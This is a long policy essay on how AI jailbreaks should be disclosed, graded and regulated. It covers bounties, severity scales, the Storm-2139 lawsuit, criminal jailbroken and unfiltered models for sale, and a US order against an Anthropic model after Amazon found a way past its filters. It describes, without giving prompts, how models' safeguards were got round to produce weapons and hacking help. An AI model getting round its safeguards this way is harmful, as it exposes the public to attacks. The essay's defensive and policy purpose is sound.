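Publishing a jailbreak is less useful as a warning than publishing a flaw in a lock or a program. Someone who learns that a lock is defective can buy another, and an administrator who reads about a bug can switch off the affected program. But a person harmed by an attacker using a jailbroken chatbot may never have been the developer's customer, and could have done little with the warning. The developer also has less commercial reason to fix the problem quietly, because the people it endangers can't take their business elsewhere.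 Schneier's point about incentives may therefore apply more strongly to AI than to ordinary software, though his point about informed customers applies less.

The historical cases also had lower stakes. Felten's paper threatened music sales, and the MIT students' lawyers stressed that the MBTA risked only lost fares. We can learn little from either case about a universal jailbreak that helps people build weapons.

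Many defenders of publication would accept some restraint. InfoWorld's *The full disclosure debate* defines strict full disclosure as publishing everything as soon as possible, even if the vendor has not been told and no defence exists. Schneier thought it a good idea to give vendors a head start, as long as they knew that publication would follow. Shostack + Friends Blog's *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006), a reply to an earlier post by Schneier, argues that vendors act because of the threat of disclosure. Phil Zimmermann, who created the encryption program PGP, told The Tech that researchers traditionally gave software vendors at least a month before publishing, and hardware vendors longer. He would have given the MBTA more time, but he still favoured public disclosure because scrutiny helps to force repairs.

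These people would not accept a law that lets the vendor decide when the delay ends. A company that knows a researcher will publish a flaw in a month has a reason to fix it quickly. If publication were a crime until the company fixed the flaw, the company could keep the researcher quiet indefinitely by doing nothing.

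## The case for reporting first and publishing later

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between secrecy and full disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. The delay, called an embargo, gives the vendor time to protect its customers, while the prospect of publication keeps pressure on the vendor to fix the flaw. Supporters want the same arrangement for jailbreaks. It requires somewhere to send the report and a date after which the researcher can publish, which AI companies often do not provide.

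### From report to publication

The procedure for a jailbreak would have the same five steps as the procedure for a software flaw.

1. Report. The researcher privately sends the developer the method, with enough evidence for someone else to repeat it.
2. Confirm. The developer acknowledges the report and checks that the method works.
3. Grade. The developer or an outside body judges how much harm the jailbreak could do, and so how urgently it needs a fix.
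4. Fix. The developer changes the model or its filters while everyone involved keeps the method private.
5. Publish. The researcher describes the finding and gets public credit for it.

The oldest model for reporting first and publishing later is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 1988 it has received reports of software flaws, arranged fixes with the affected vendors and published advisories afterwards. By default it publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix is ready. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend CERT/CC as a model for AI because no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely.

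Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularized a 90-day deadline for vendors to fix the flaws it reports. If the vendor issues a fix in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway.

According to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*, Anthropic will cut its disclosure deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30 for reports it makes from January 1, 2027. The policy covers flaws that Claude finds in other organisations' software, not flaws that outsiders find in Anthropic's products.

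At least one organisation already applies a disclosure deadline to AI models. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates them, will generally wait no more than 60 days after notifying the developer of a publicly available system before publishing. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, allows a longer delay only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. Transluce may skip advance notice for developers with a record of retaliating against researchers.

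### Developers with no channel for reports

Many developers have no concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI explicitly excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where they had such programmes. Those programmes deal with conventional problems, such as one user getting into another's account.

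Under its bounty programme, SpaceXAI tells people to report problems with its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper reported a chemical-weapons jailbreak to that address and received only an automatic reply. One case doesn't show how the company treats reports in general, but a reporting channel isn't working if no person replies to a report of that kind. Barton-Cooper also had no outside body to turn to.

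Well-connected researchers do somewhat better. Gleave, who has contacts at many developers, reports that the companies listen to him but dispute how serious a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act. Both men have sometimes needed personal contacts, which most researchers don't have, to get a finding to the right team.

Google says a disclosure programme is unsuitable for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. A second form, for unlawful content, warns that Google may take no action. Neither route has a place to explain how the jailbreak works, so Google learns that the model gave one bad answer but may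 never learn how to reproduce it.

The two also dispute Google's premise, because some techniques let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's quick fix for the method that Amazon reported in June supports them, at least for that method. Google is probably right about some other jailbreaks, which exploit abilities that the model needs for legitimate work. A slow fix is a reason to agree on a longer embargo, but it doesn't justify giving researchers no way to send the details.

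Fear of lawsuits may be another reason companies don't acknowledge reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer which records the risks of its models may be creating evidence of its own negligence. A company that never acknowledges a report has less to hand over in court. The motive is plausible, but the two critics name no company that ignored a report because of it.

AI flaws other than jailbreaks also go unreported. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) wrote that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several are affected. They attributed this to a lack of legal protection and reporting channels, and proposed remedies including a standard report form and bounties for flaws of all kinds.

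### Bounties and secrecy

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological and other mass-casualty weapons. Anthropic also has a separate, newer channel for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking. The comparison below, drawn from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, shows that the terms differ a great deal.

| | OpenAI's biology bounty | Anthropic's biology bounty | Anthropic's cyber channel |
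|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | People the company accepts | People the company accepts | Anyone |
| Secrecy agreement | Covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications | Covers all jailbreaks, including resolved ones | None |
| Publication | Only with the company's consent | Only with the company's consent | Allowed once the researcher has agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| Telling other affected developers | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
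| Payment | Yes | Yes | No |

Unlike coordinated disclosure as CERT/CC practises it, the biology bounties require secrecy with no end date. A researcher who reports a jailbreak may still be unable to mention it years after the company has fixed it. Warning a competitor whose model is vulnerable to the same jailbreak may also break the agreement, and governments may not hear of the jailbreak either.

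Some secrecy about biological weapons is justified because a model's answer about a pathogen stays useful after the developer blocks the jailbreak that produced it. This justifies keeping the answers, and perhaps the exact prompts, secret permanently, but not forbidding a researcher to say, for example, that a universal jailbreak existed in March and that the company took until June to fix it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to divide the material this way, and their proposed agreement would also let researchers report a weakness to governments and to other developers whose models share it. They attribute the cyber channel's better terms to outside pressure on Anthropic, which set up the channel after the US government intervened over Fable 5. The channel shows that a leading developer can accept reports without a secrecy agreement, but it is too new to show whether researchers will respect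 the agreed timing.

Even the cyber channel has no published deadline comparable to Project Zero's. The researcher has to agree the timing with Anthropic, which could keep asking for more time. Yet from January, Anthropic will expect other organisations to fix serious flaws within 30 days. Jailbreaks can be harder to fix than software flaws, which may justify a longer period for Anthropic, but it could still publish a deadline.

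Secrecy agreements have also spread through ordinary bug bounties, where security researchers have criticised them. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asks why anyone would sign one just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when the organisation may not pay. People who refuse to sign have few other options. Many jailbreakers post their findings on X, and Anthropic has warned that a shortage of legitimate, well-paid channels could lead a malicious finder to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

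Some skilled people may stay away from programmes that require secrecy. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, most of the comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, were critical, and one person with a close interest in the subject thought the secrecy agreement was a lot to ask. Forum comments are poor evidence of how many good researchers a programme loses. OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing how many people it invites and how many decline.

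### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

The developer usually grades the report using criteria the researcher can't see, and it has a commercial interest in a low grade. Two companies may grade the same jailbreak differently. The grade affects how quickly the company acts and may affect what it pays, so a researcher who can't appeal has good reason to want the criteria published.

Anthropic published a draft of such criteria, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in summer 2026. It worked on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Graders score each jailbreak on four axes, and the scale covers only jailbreaks for hacking.

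| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have | The model gives them nothing new | The model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the method works on | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many |
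| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill an attacker who knows the method needs to turn it into a working attack | The attacker must be very skilled at using language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the method | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

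The grader adds up the scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however well known it is. Unreliable answers also reduce the capability gain, because the attacker still needs expertise to pick out the good ones.

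The grader can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. Reasons to raise it include, for example, that the jailbreak has already produced a critical new flaw in widely used software, or that it becomes much more dangerous when combined with another unfixed jailbreak. This rule limits how far a developer can play down a result after the scoring, but the developer can still be too generous to itself when it gives the four scores.

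Publishing a jailbreak changes its score. Suppose a researcher spends four months finding a jailbreak that gets a hosted model to identify several kinds of software flaw that other tools miss, then reports it only to the developer. Assume it scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 2 for ease of weaponisation, each on a scale from 0 to 4. It scores 0 for discoverability because a trusted person is keeping the method confidential, so the total is 7.

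The researcher then posts the method online before the developer has fixed it. The model's behaviour and the first three scores stay the same, but discoverability goes from 0 to 4, so the total rises to 11. The level may also rise, depending on the cut-offs. If the post included software that ran the whole attack, ease of weaponisation would go up as well.

By contrast, a simple jailbreak that any determined user could find in an afternoon gets the full score for discoverability from the start, so keeping it secret does not lower the total. This matches Schneier's objection that attackers can find flaws on their own. An embargo is more useful for a jailbreak that was hard to discover than for one that combines tricks that are already public.

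A developer can also give a jailbreak a lower score on the discoverability axis because the researcher has responsibly reported it in confidence, and may then feel less urgency about fixing it. A publication deadline would correct this, since the developer would know that the score would rise on a particular date.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) likens the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. The proposal grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft.

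A common scale would let a government compare one company's "high" with another's, but companies would still be grading themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want an appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would show how often each company did so.

### A clearing house

In the longer term, the two would hand most of this work to an independent clearing house. It would accept reports all year, check who was submitting them, and grade them on a common scale with help from outside specialists. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund the developers contributed to, and release figures on how long each company took to fix its models.

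A clearing house could set a single disclosure date when one problem affects several companies. In late July 2026, the security firm Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular regarded this as one issue, but the four companies disclosed it separately, Google last, so the public learned of it in stages. The issue was not a jailbreak, but a jailbreak that worked on all four companies' models would present the same difficulty, because the first company to publish could expose the other three.

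Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that developers' own evaluations were not enough and called for a better system for outsiders to disclose flaws. The group, 34 people from fields including machine learning, law, security and policy, proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass standardized reports to everyone affected.

Part of the reporting system now exists. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free, open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's existing process. A researcher with no contacts at a company can therefore reach an experienced coordinator. But the tool is at an early stage, and CERT/CC can't make a developer respond. It can only threaten to publish after the delay, and carrying out that threat is uncomfortable when the finding is a working way to get weapons advice.

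The companies also share information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists a March 2025 information-sharing agreement and a February 2026 update on sharing threats and vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Outsiders currently can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member reaches the others.

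A clearing house would bring new risks. Criminals and intelligence services would want to steal its collection of working jailbreaks for the most capable models. The developers would pay for the bounties and help to write the grading scale, so the clearing house would need protection against their influence. Some researchers would object to sending details to governments, which may want to use the jailbreaks themselves. The identity checks would also deter people who publish under a pseudonym, such as Pliny the Liberator, and who now have the least reason to report privately.

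### When no full fix exists

An embargo on a software flaw usually ends when the flaw is fixed, but some jailbreaks have no foreseeable fix. Anthropic allows graders to raise the severity rating of these jailbreaks, so those most worth keeping private may also have no obvious point at which to end the embargo.

For a hosted model, the delay is still useful even if the developer can't completely repair the flaw. The developer can search its records for people already using the method and close their accounts. It can add a filter that catches most attempts, even if it also blocks some harmless requests, and later replace it with something better. It can also warn other developers. These measures all work better before the method is public.

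When the embargo ends, the researcher still has to decide how much to reveal. Under Transluce's policy, that depends partly on the type of flaw. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks and a few other severe weaknesses as security vulnerabilities, which it generally reports to the developer first. For most other behavioral flaws, such as flattery or hate speech, it decides case by case, considering whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public more than a warning that lets people choose a safer product.

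The policy's definition of a security vulnerability also requires a feasible technical fix. A universal jailbreak with no fix is therefore severe enough for the category but doesn't meet the definition. An exception for the most dangerous cases lets Transluce withhold details, possibly permanently, if they would mainly benefit malicious actors. This applies especially to open-weight models and other systems that nobody can patch.

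Reporting first works least well for open-weight models. A private report lets the developer improve the next version, and companies that host the model can add their own filters, but neither step protects the copies that people have already downloaded, however long the embargo lasts. A researcher can protect the public from misuse of those copies only by leaving details out of the publication.

MLCommons, a consortium that builds standard tests for AI, has taken this approach. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tried known jailbreak techniques on eight open-weight models in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. The share of unsafe answers rose from about 11 per cent without a jailbreak to about 19 per cent with one. They published an overall grade for each model, the broad categories of technique and the scoring rules. They withheld the prompts, the templates, the code and even the names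 of the specific techniques.

Maple and colleagues reasoned that nobody can take back a published result, so they judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause and asked whether knowledge was the main thing attackers lacked. They scrutinized results on weapons of mass destruction especially closely, because such weapons can do catastrophic harm and are hard to make without specialist knowledge. They expect never to publish anything on that subject more detailed than an average across all the models.

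Child-safety experts told MLCommons that figures for each model on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that fight it. MLCommons expects to publish those figures once it can give reliable margins of error. The people most worried about a harm may therefore want more information about it, and a blanket ban on the most sensitive subjects would hinder them.

Withholding the prompts is also meant to prevent a developer from training its model to refuse those exact requests, which would earn a better grade without making the model any safer. But other researchers can't check a result if they can't see how the consortium produced it. MLCommons keeps the full records for auditors and researchers it authorises, and one of its member organisations has reviewed the techniques. This is better than asking readers to trust the consortium, although the consortium still decides who gets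 access.

The UK government's AI Security Institute published jailbreak research in February 2026, six weeks after notifying the companies, and withheld the code. For jailbreaks without a full fix, then, coordinated disclosure means publishing less as well as publishing later. The researcher describes the weakness but withholds the working prompt and the automated tool. Whether that is enough depends on how easily a capable reader, or another AI model, can work out the prompt from the description.

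### China's compulsory version

Researchers and companies in the West follow these procedures voluntarily or by contract, but China has made a version of them compulsory for software and hardware. Its Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, which took effect on September 1, 2021, require a vendor that learns of a flaw in its product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days and to repair it promptly.

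The regulations also forbid people who find flaws from publishing them before the vendor has a remedy. Anyone who thinks earlier publication is necessary must consult the vendor and report to the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which then assess the request. The regulations forbid publishing tools made specifically for attacks that exploit flaws, and giving details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the vendor.

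The sequence resembles coordinated disclosure but creates different incentives. The researcher cannot set a deadline, so a slow vendor need not fear publication. The pressure to repair the flaw comes from officials, who learn of it within days and can keep it from the public. An official who would rather exploit the flaw than see it fixed could keep it secret for longer than CERT/CC's 45-day limit would allow.

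The Log4Shell flaw tested the system within months. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found it and followed coordinated disclosure practice by telling the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the affected software. Chinese media reported in December 2021 that the industry ministry had suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

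The regulations were written for conventional flaws, and it is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as one. If it does, a researcher in China could warn a foreign developer about a jailbreak of its model but could not send the details to an international clearing house. The penalties in the draft cybercrime law would add to the risk.

A government could require coordinated disclosure without silencing researchers by putting the duty on developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a clearing house could give regulators a basis for mandatory deadlines for fixes. Developers would then have to answer each report and act on it by a set date, after which the researcher would be free to publish.

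## The case for acting on users, sellers and developers instead

Some people would, as a general rule, aim the law at users, sellers and developers rather than at people who write jailbreak guides. A duty on developers to repair reported flaws is one example of this approach.

Supporters of this approach argue mainly that a single guide has readers with very different purposes. The same text may help a fraudster, a security tester and a novelist whose chatbot won't write a murder scene. A ban on publication treats these readers alike, so supporters prefer to regulate what each reader does with the guide. Fraud and making abuse images are also already crimes, whatever tools the offender uses, so prosecutors know how to prove them.

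Punishing users usually means acting late. The police can arrest someone for an attempt or a conspiracy before anyone gets hurt, but only if they hear about it, and often only the developer can see what the person is asking the model. Sellers are a more promising target because closing one service can cut off many users at once.

### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

The best-documented case against sellers began in late July 2024, when Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' accounts on its Azure OpenAI Service to make forbidden images. Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E, through this service. The intruders had stolen API keys, the passwords that a customer's software sends with each request. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that they made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who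 had not consented.

Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators (who wrote the tools), providers (who adapted and supplied them) and users (who made the images). Providers often offered several tiers of service at different prices. Customers got a simple program for requesting images, detailed instructions for producing forbidden material, and access to a model through someone else's account. Microsoft could sue without needing a law against misuse instructions.

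Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia on December 19, 2024 (Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024)). Two months later it named four of them, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The amended complaint makes seven claims, most of which depend on stolen keys.

| Legal claim | What Microsoft alleges | Does it depend on the stolen keys? |
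|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | The defendants entered its computers without authorisation | Yes |
| DMCA, breaking a digital lock | They got past the key checks and content filters that control access to copyrighted software | Partly |
| DMCA, supplying tools | They offered technology and services designed mainly for that purpose | Partly |
| Lanham Act, the federal trademark law | They spread images whose hidden data named Microsoft as the source | No |
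| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) | They ran a continuing enterprise through fraud | Yes |
| Trespass to chattels, a Virginia claim for interfering with property | They used and burdened its computers without permission | Yes |
| Tortious interference, a Virginia claim for disrupting contracts | They drained the accounts of paying customers | Yes |

Most of Microsoft's claims would not apply to someone who pays for an account and jailbreaks the model. But Microsoft sued three of the defendants for unauthorised access alone, and they do not appear to have made any forbidden images.

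In its DMCA claims, Microsoft argues that its content filters are creative works protected by copyright, and that the defendants gained access to parts of its software by bypassing those filters. If a court accepted this, a paying customer who jailbroke a model might also be breaking the anti-circumvention law. Under each of the two DMCA claims, Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million.

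The claim about supplying tools also shows that a rule on sellers can affect publishers. Storm-2139's image program was available on a public web page. A programmer who posted similar software for free and never sold access to anything might face the same claim.

### What the suit achieved

The court quickly issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. A GitHub code repository also went offline, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content*. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that after the filings became public in January 2025, members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, some posted the names and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, and others emailed the lawyers to blame other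 members.

Microsoft takes this as evidence of deterrence. It shows alarm, but nobody has measured how many customers gave up and how many found another seller. According to the complaint itself, the group would have kept using the stolen keys after September 2024 if Microsoft had not cancelled and replaced them. A technical measure had therefore cut off at least that access three months before the lawsuit.

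In February 2025 Microsoft said it was preparing to refer members of Storm-2139 to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. It withheld the names of two Americans to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. No final judgment or arrest seems to have followed. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases with entries up to June 2026, mentions arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two other cases, but only the seizure of websites for Storm-2139.

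Courts can also issue orders against users. In June 2026 a federal judge in New York barred an alleged Chinese crime group from using Google's Gemini and other AI tools for text-message scams (Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*). The order covers how the group uses the models, so it applies whether or not the members need a jailbreak. It is unlikely to deter people in China, but it may help Google get accounts and websites closed.

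### Jailbroken and unfiltered models for sale in 2026

Two services that appeared in 2026 show how differently a rule on sellers and a rule on guides would work. Researchers at the security firm Cato Networks followed a Russian-speaking criminal who calls himself Trim. On March 31 he posted a Claude jailbreaking tutorial on a Russian-language forum. By June 21 he had a commercial product, built on the same methods, that scans websites for weaknesses and writes a report. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and named partners who would help him make money from it.

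A rule aimed only at sellers would not have applied to Trim for almost three months, while other criminals read his tutorial. One forum member confirmed in a detailed technical reply that the methods worked. A ban on jailbreak guides would have covered the tutorial from the first day, but enforcing it against a pseudonymous author on a Russian-language forum would have been as hard as enforcing a ban on the product.

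The other service, Luciferus, does not need a jailbreak. The security firm Sophos found it advertised on a hacking forum on August 24 as a model that answers without moral or ethical restrictions. The advertisement listed subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, but the service's website used different names for the tiers and listed prices from $22 to about $47. Sophos could not verify the seller's claim that the model was proprietary and suspected, with low confidence, that the service runs on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

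Sophos asked the cheapest tier of Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, and it supplied code. The researchers did not run the code, so they showed that Luciferus answers criminal requests but not that its answers work. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, explains that a model without safeguards is commercially attractive because it keeps working, whereas a jailbroken ChatGPT or Claude stops working for the seller's customers once the developer blocks the method.

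A law against selling AI services for crime would cover Luciferus, while a ban on jailbreak guides would not, and a duty on developers of hosted models would barely affect it. The law would need to depend on how the seller markets the service or what the seller knows about the buyers, because people also have lawful reasons to use an unfiltered model, including security research and fiction. Advertising on a hacking forum would be useful evidence, but a careful seller could describe the same model as a tool for professionals.

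### Usage policies and account bans

Developers can close the accounts of users who break the rules in their contracts, without waiting for a court. Microsoft's customer agreement, as quoted in the Storm-2139 complaint, forbids customers from working around technical limitations in its products or renting the products out. A separate code of conduct bans uses such as stalking, deception and the production of sexually explicit material.

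For the Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft enforces these rules in stages.

1. Automated classifiers check requests and answers for harmful content and rate its severity.
2. Other software looks for patterns in each customer's use, such as how often harmful content appears.
3. Authorised employees may read the material that the software has flagged, and confirm or correct its judgement.
4. Microsoft emails the customer when it confirms abuse. Except in severe or repeated cases, the customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

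To monitor for misuse, Microsoft stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Approved customers with sensitive data can have the monitoring turned off, and Microsoft then stores nothing. This protects confidential work, but it also makes Microsoft less likely to notice if one of those customers, or someone with a stolen key, misuses the service.

An account ban can take effect within hours, wherever the user lives, but it is easy to get round. Boko Haram's AI users, for example, could switch accounts. Trim said he had paid a reseller on the messaging service Telegram $4 for a Claude key. If a criminal uses a stolen key, closing the account hurts the customer it was stolen from. Tighter identity checks would make bans more effective but somewhat reduce everyone else's privacy.

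Private rules can also affect legitimate researchers. The clause about technical limitations applies to an academic who wants to report a weakness as well as to a criminal, unless Microsoft's agreement or product documents give permission. A company that applied such a clause strictly could punish unwelcome research without going to court, and the researcher would have few ways to object. A legal right to publish would not help researchers much if they lost their accounts for doing the research.

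### GitHub's rules on exploit code

Websites that host code have faced a similar problem with exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. In March 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed a researcher's demonstration of an attack on Microsoft's Exchange email servers. Criminals were attacking those servers at the time, but many security researchers objected to the removal, and some suspected GitHub of protecting its parent company.

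GitHub revised its policy that June to explicitly allow exploit code and other material that both attackers and defenders can use. The policy forbids using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malicious software to victims. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict a particular item to disrupt an ongoing attack, usually by requiring readers to log in. It would remove the item only as a last resort.

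GitHub's policy judges material by how people are using it on the site, and the response is meant to be limited. Applied to jailbreaks, it would leave a research tool online but remove a repository that forms part of a resale service. But GitHub wrote the policy for attacks on computers. A jailbreak that produces weapons advice or sexual images of a real person may cause no technical harm, so a host would need to extend the rule to other kinds of harm. The host would also have to decide what to do about a prompt that criminals copy once and never need to download again.

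### The order against Fable 5

The most dramatic action so far was against a developer. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also spoke to US officials (ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*). Amazon has not confirmed this. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those conversations private.

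On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check every user's nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. They were the first specific frontier models known to have come under US export controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

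On June 26 the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but its letter did not restore access to Fable 5 (Mayer Brown, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day, after 18 days without it.

### The government's reasons

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern, so most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from press reports. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* mentions the call from Jassy and worries about Chinese access to Mythos. AiNews, citing Ars Technica, adds that officials feared a jailbreak that could defeat the broad filters against dangerous requests in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

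These fears had some basis. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities in Fable 5. Within three days of the release, the government had learned of a way past those safeguards. Officials who did not yet know how much the method allowed could reasonably have preferred a temporary shutdown to the risk of attacks that nobody could undo.

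But the order did not fit that danger well. It applied to foreigners, not to people who misused the model, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users were trusted defenders.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China (Just Security). But people usually use AI models remotely, and export-control experts told Reuters that the rules do not cover remote access (Miami Herald). An essay in the Harvard Law Review treats as an open question whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export controls at Commerce, later told a House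 committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

### Anthropic's tests and Moussouris's objection

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. To check, it gave the same tasks to other models, and many less capable ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that exploited the single flaw. If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak would rate CJS-0 on the draft severity scale.

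Anthropic was testing its own product while trying to get it back on the market, but it named the models it used, which makes the results easier to check for others who have the Amazon report. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The department's own specialists therefore seem to have thought well of the safeguards that had worried its leaders.

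Katie Moussouris, the bug-bounty pioneer, went further and denied that the Amazon method was a jailbreak. Anthropic had shown her the paper privately and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but it responded to the kind of requests defenders make every day when they repair software. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

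Moussouris's description supports Anthropic's claim that the result was minor, but it doesn't fully support her own claim that there was no jailbreak, because Anthropic had meant its filters to block requests to find flaws and the researchers got the model to find them anyway. It is harder to say whether Anthropic should have blocked that work at all. She thinks defenders need it, and Willison quoted her argument against removing that ability.

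Anthropic left the ability in the model and relied on its new filter, which caused more false alarms in everyday coding. When the filter blocks a request, the user sees a notice and gets an answer from Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

Anthropic has not said how many more harmless requests the filter blocks, but even a small increase could affect a lot of people. If users sent ten million coding requests a day and the filter wrongly stopped one more in every thousand, 10,000 extra requests would go to the weaker model each day. If Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the filter denies attackers almost nothing, and its main benefit may have been to get Fable 5 back on the market.

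### What the shutdown teaches researchers

A researcher who reports a jailbreak usually wants the developer to fix it. The Fable 5 order shows that a report can have much larger consequences, which the researcher can't control. Someone who uses the model for defensive work could report a flaw and cause every defender, including themselves, to lose access. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Some of them may now hesitate to send a borderline finding to a company that might pass it to officials.

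The same power could appeal to researchers whom developers ignore. Barton-Cooper's report about chemical weapons got only an automatic reply. Amazon reported a method that gave attackers nothing new, according to Anthropic's evidence, and the government took the model off the market within days. The cases involved different companies and happened eight months apart, so they are not a controlled comparison. But they suggest that the response can depend more on who makes the report than on how dangerous the jailbreak is.

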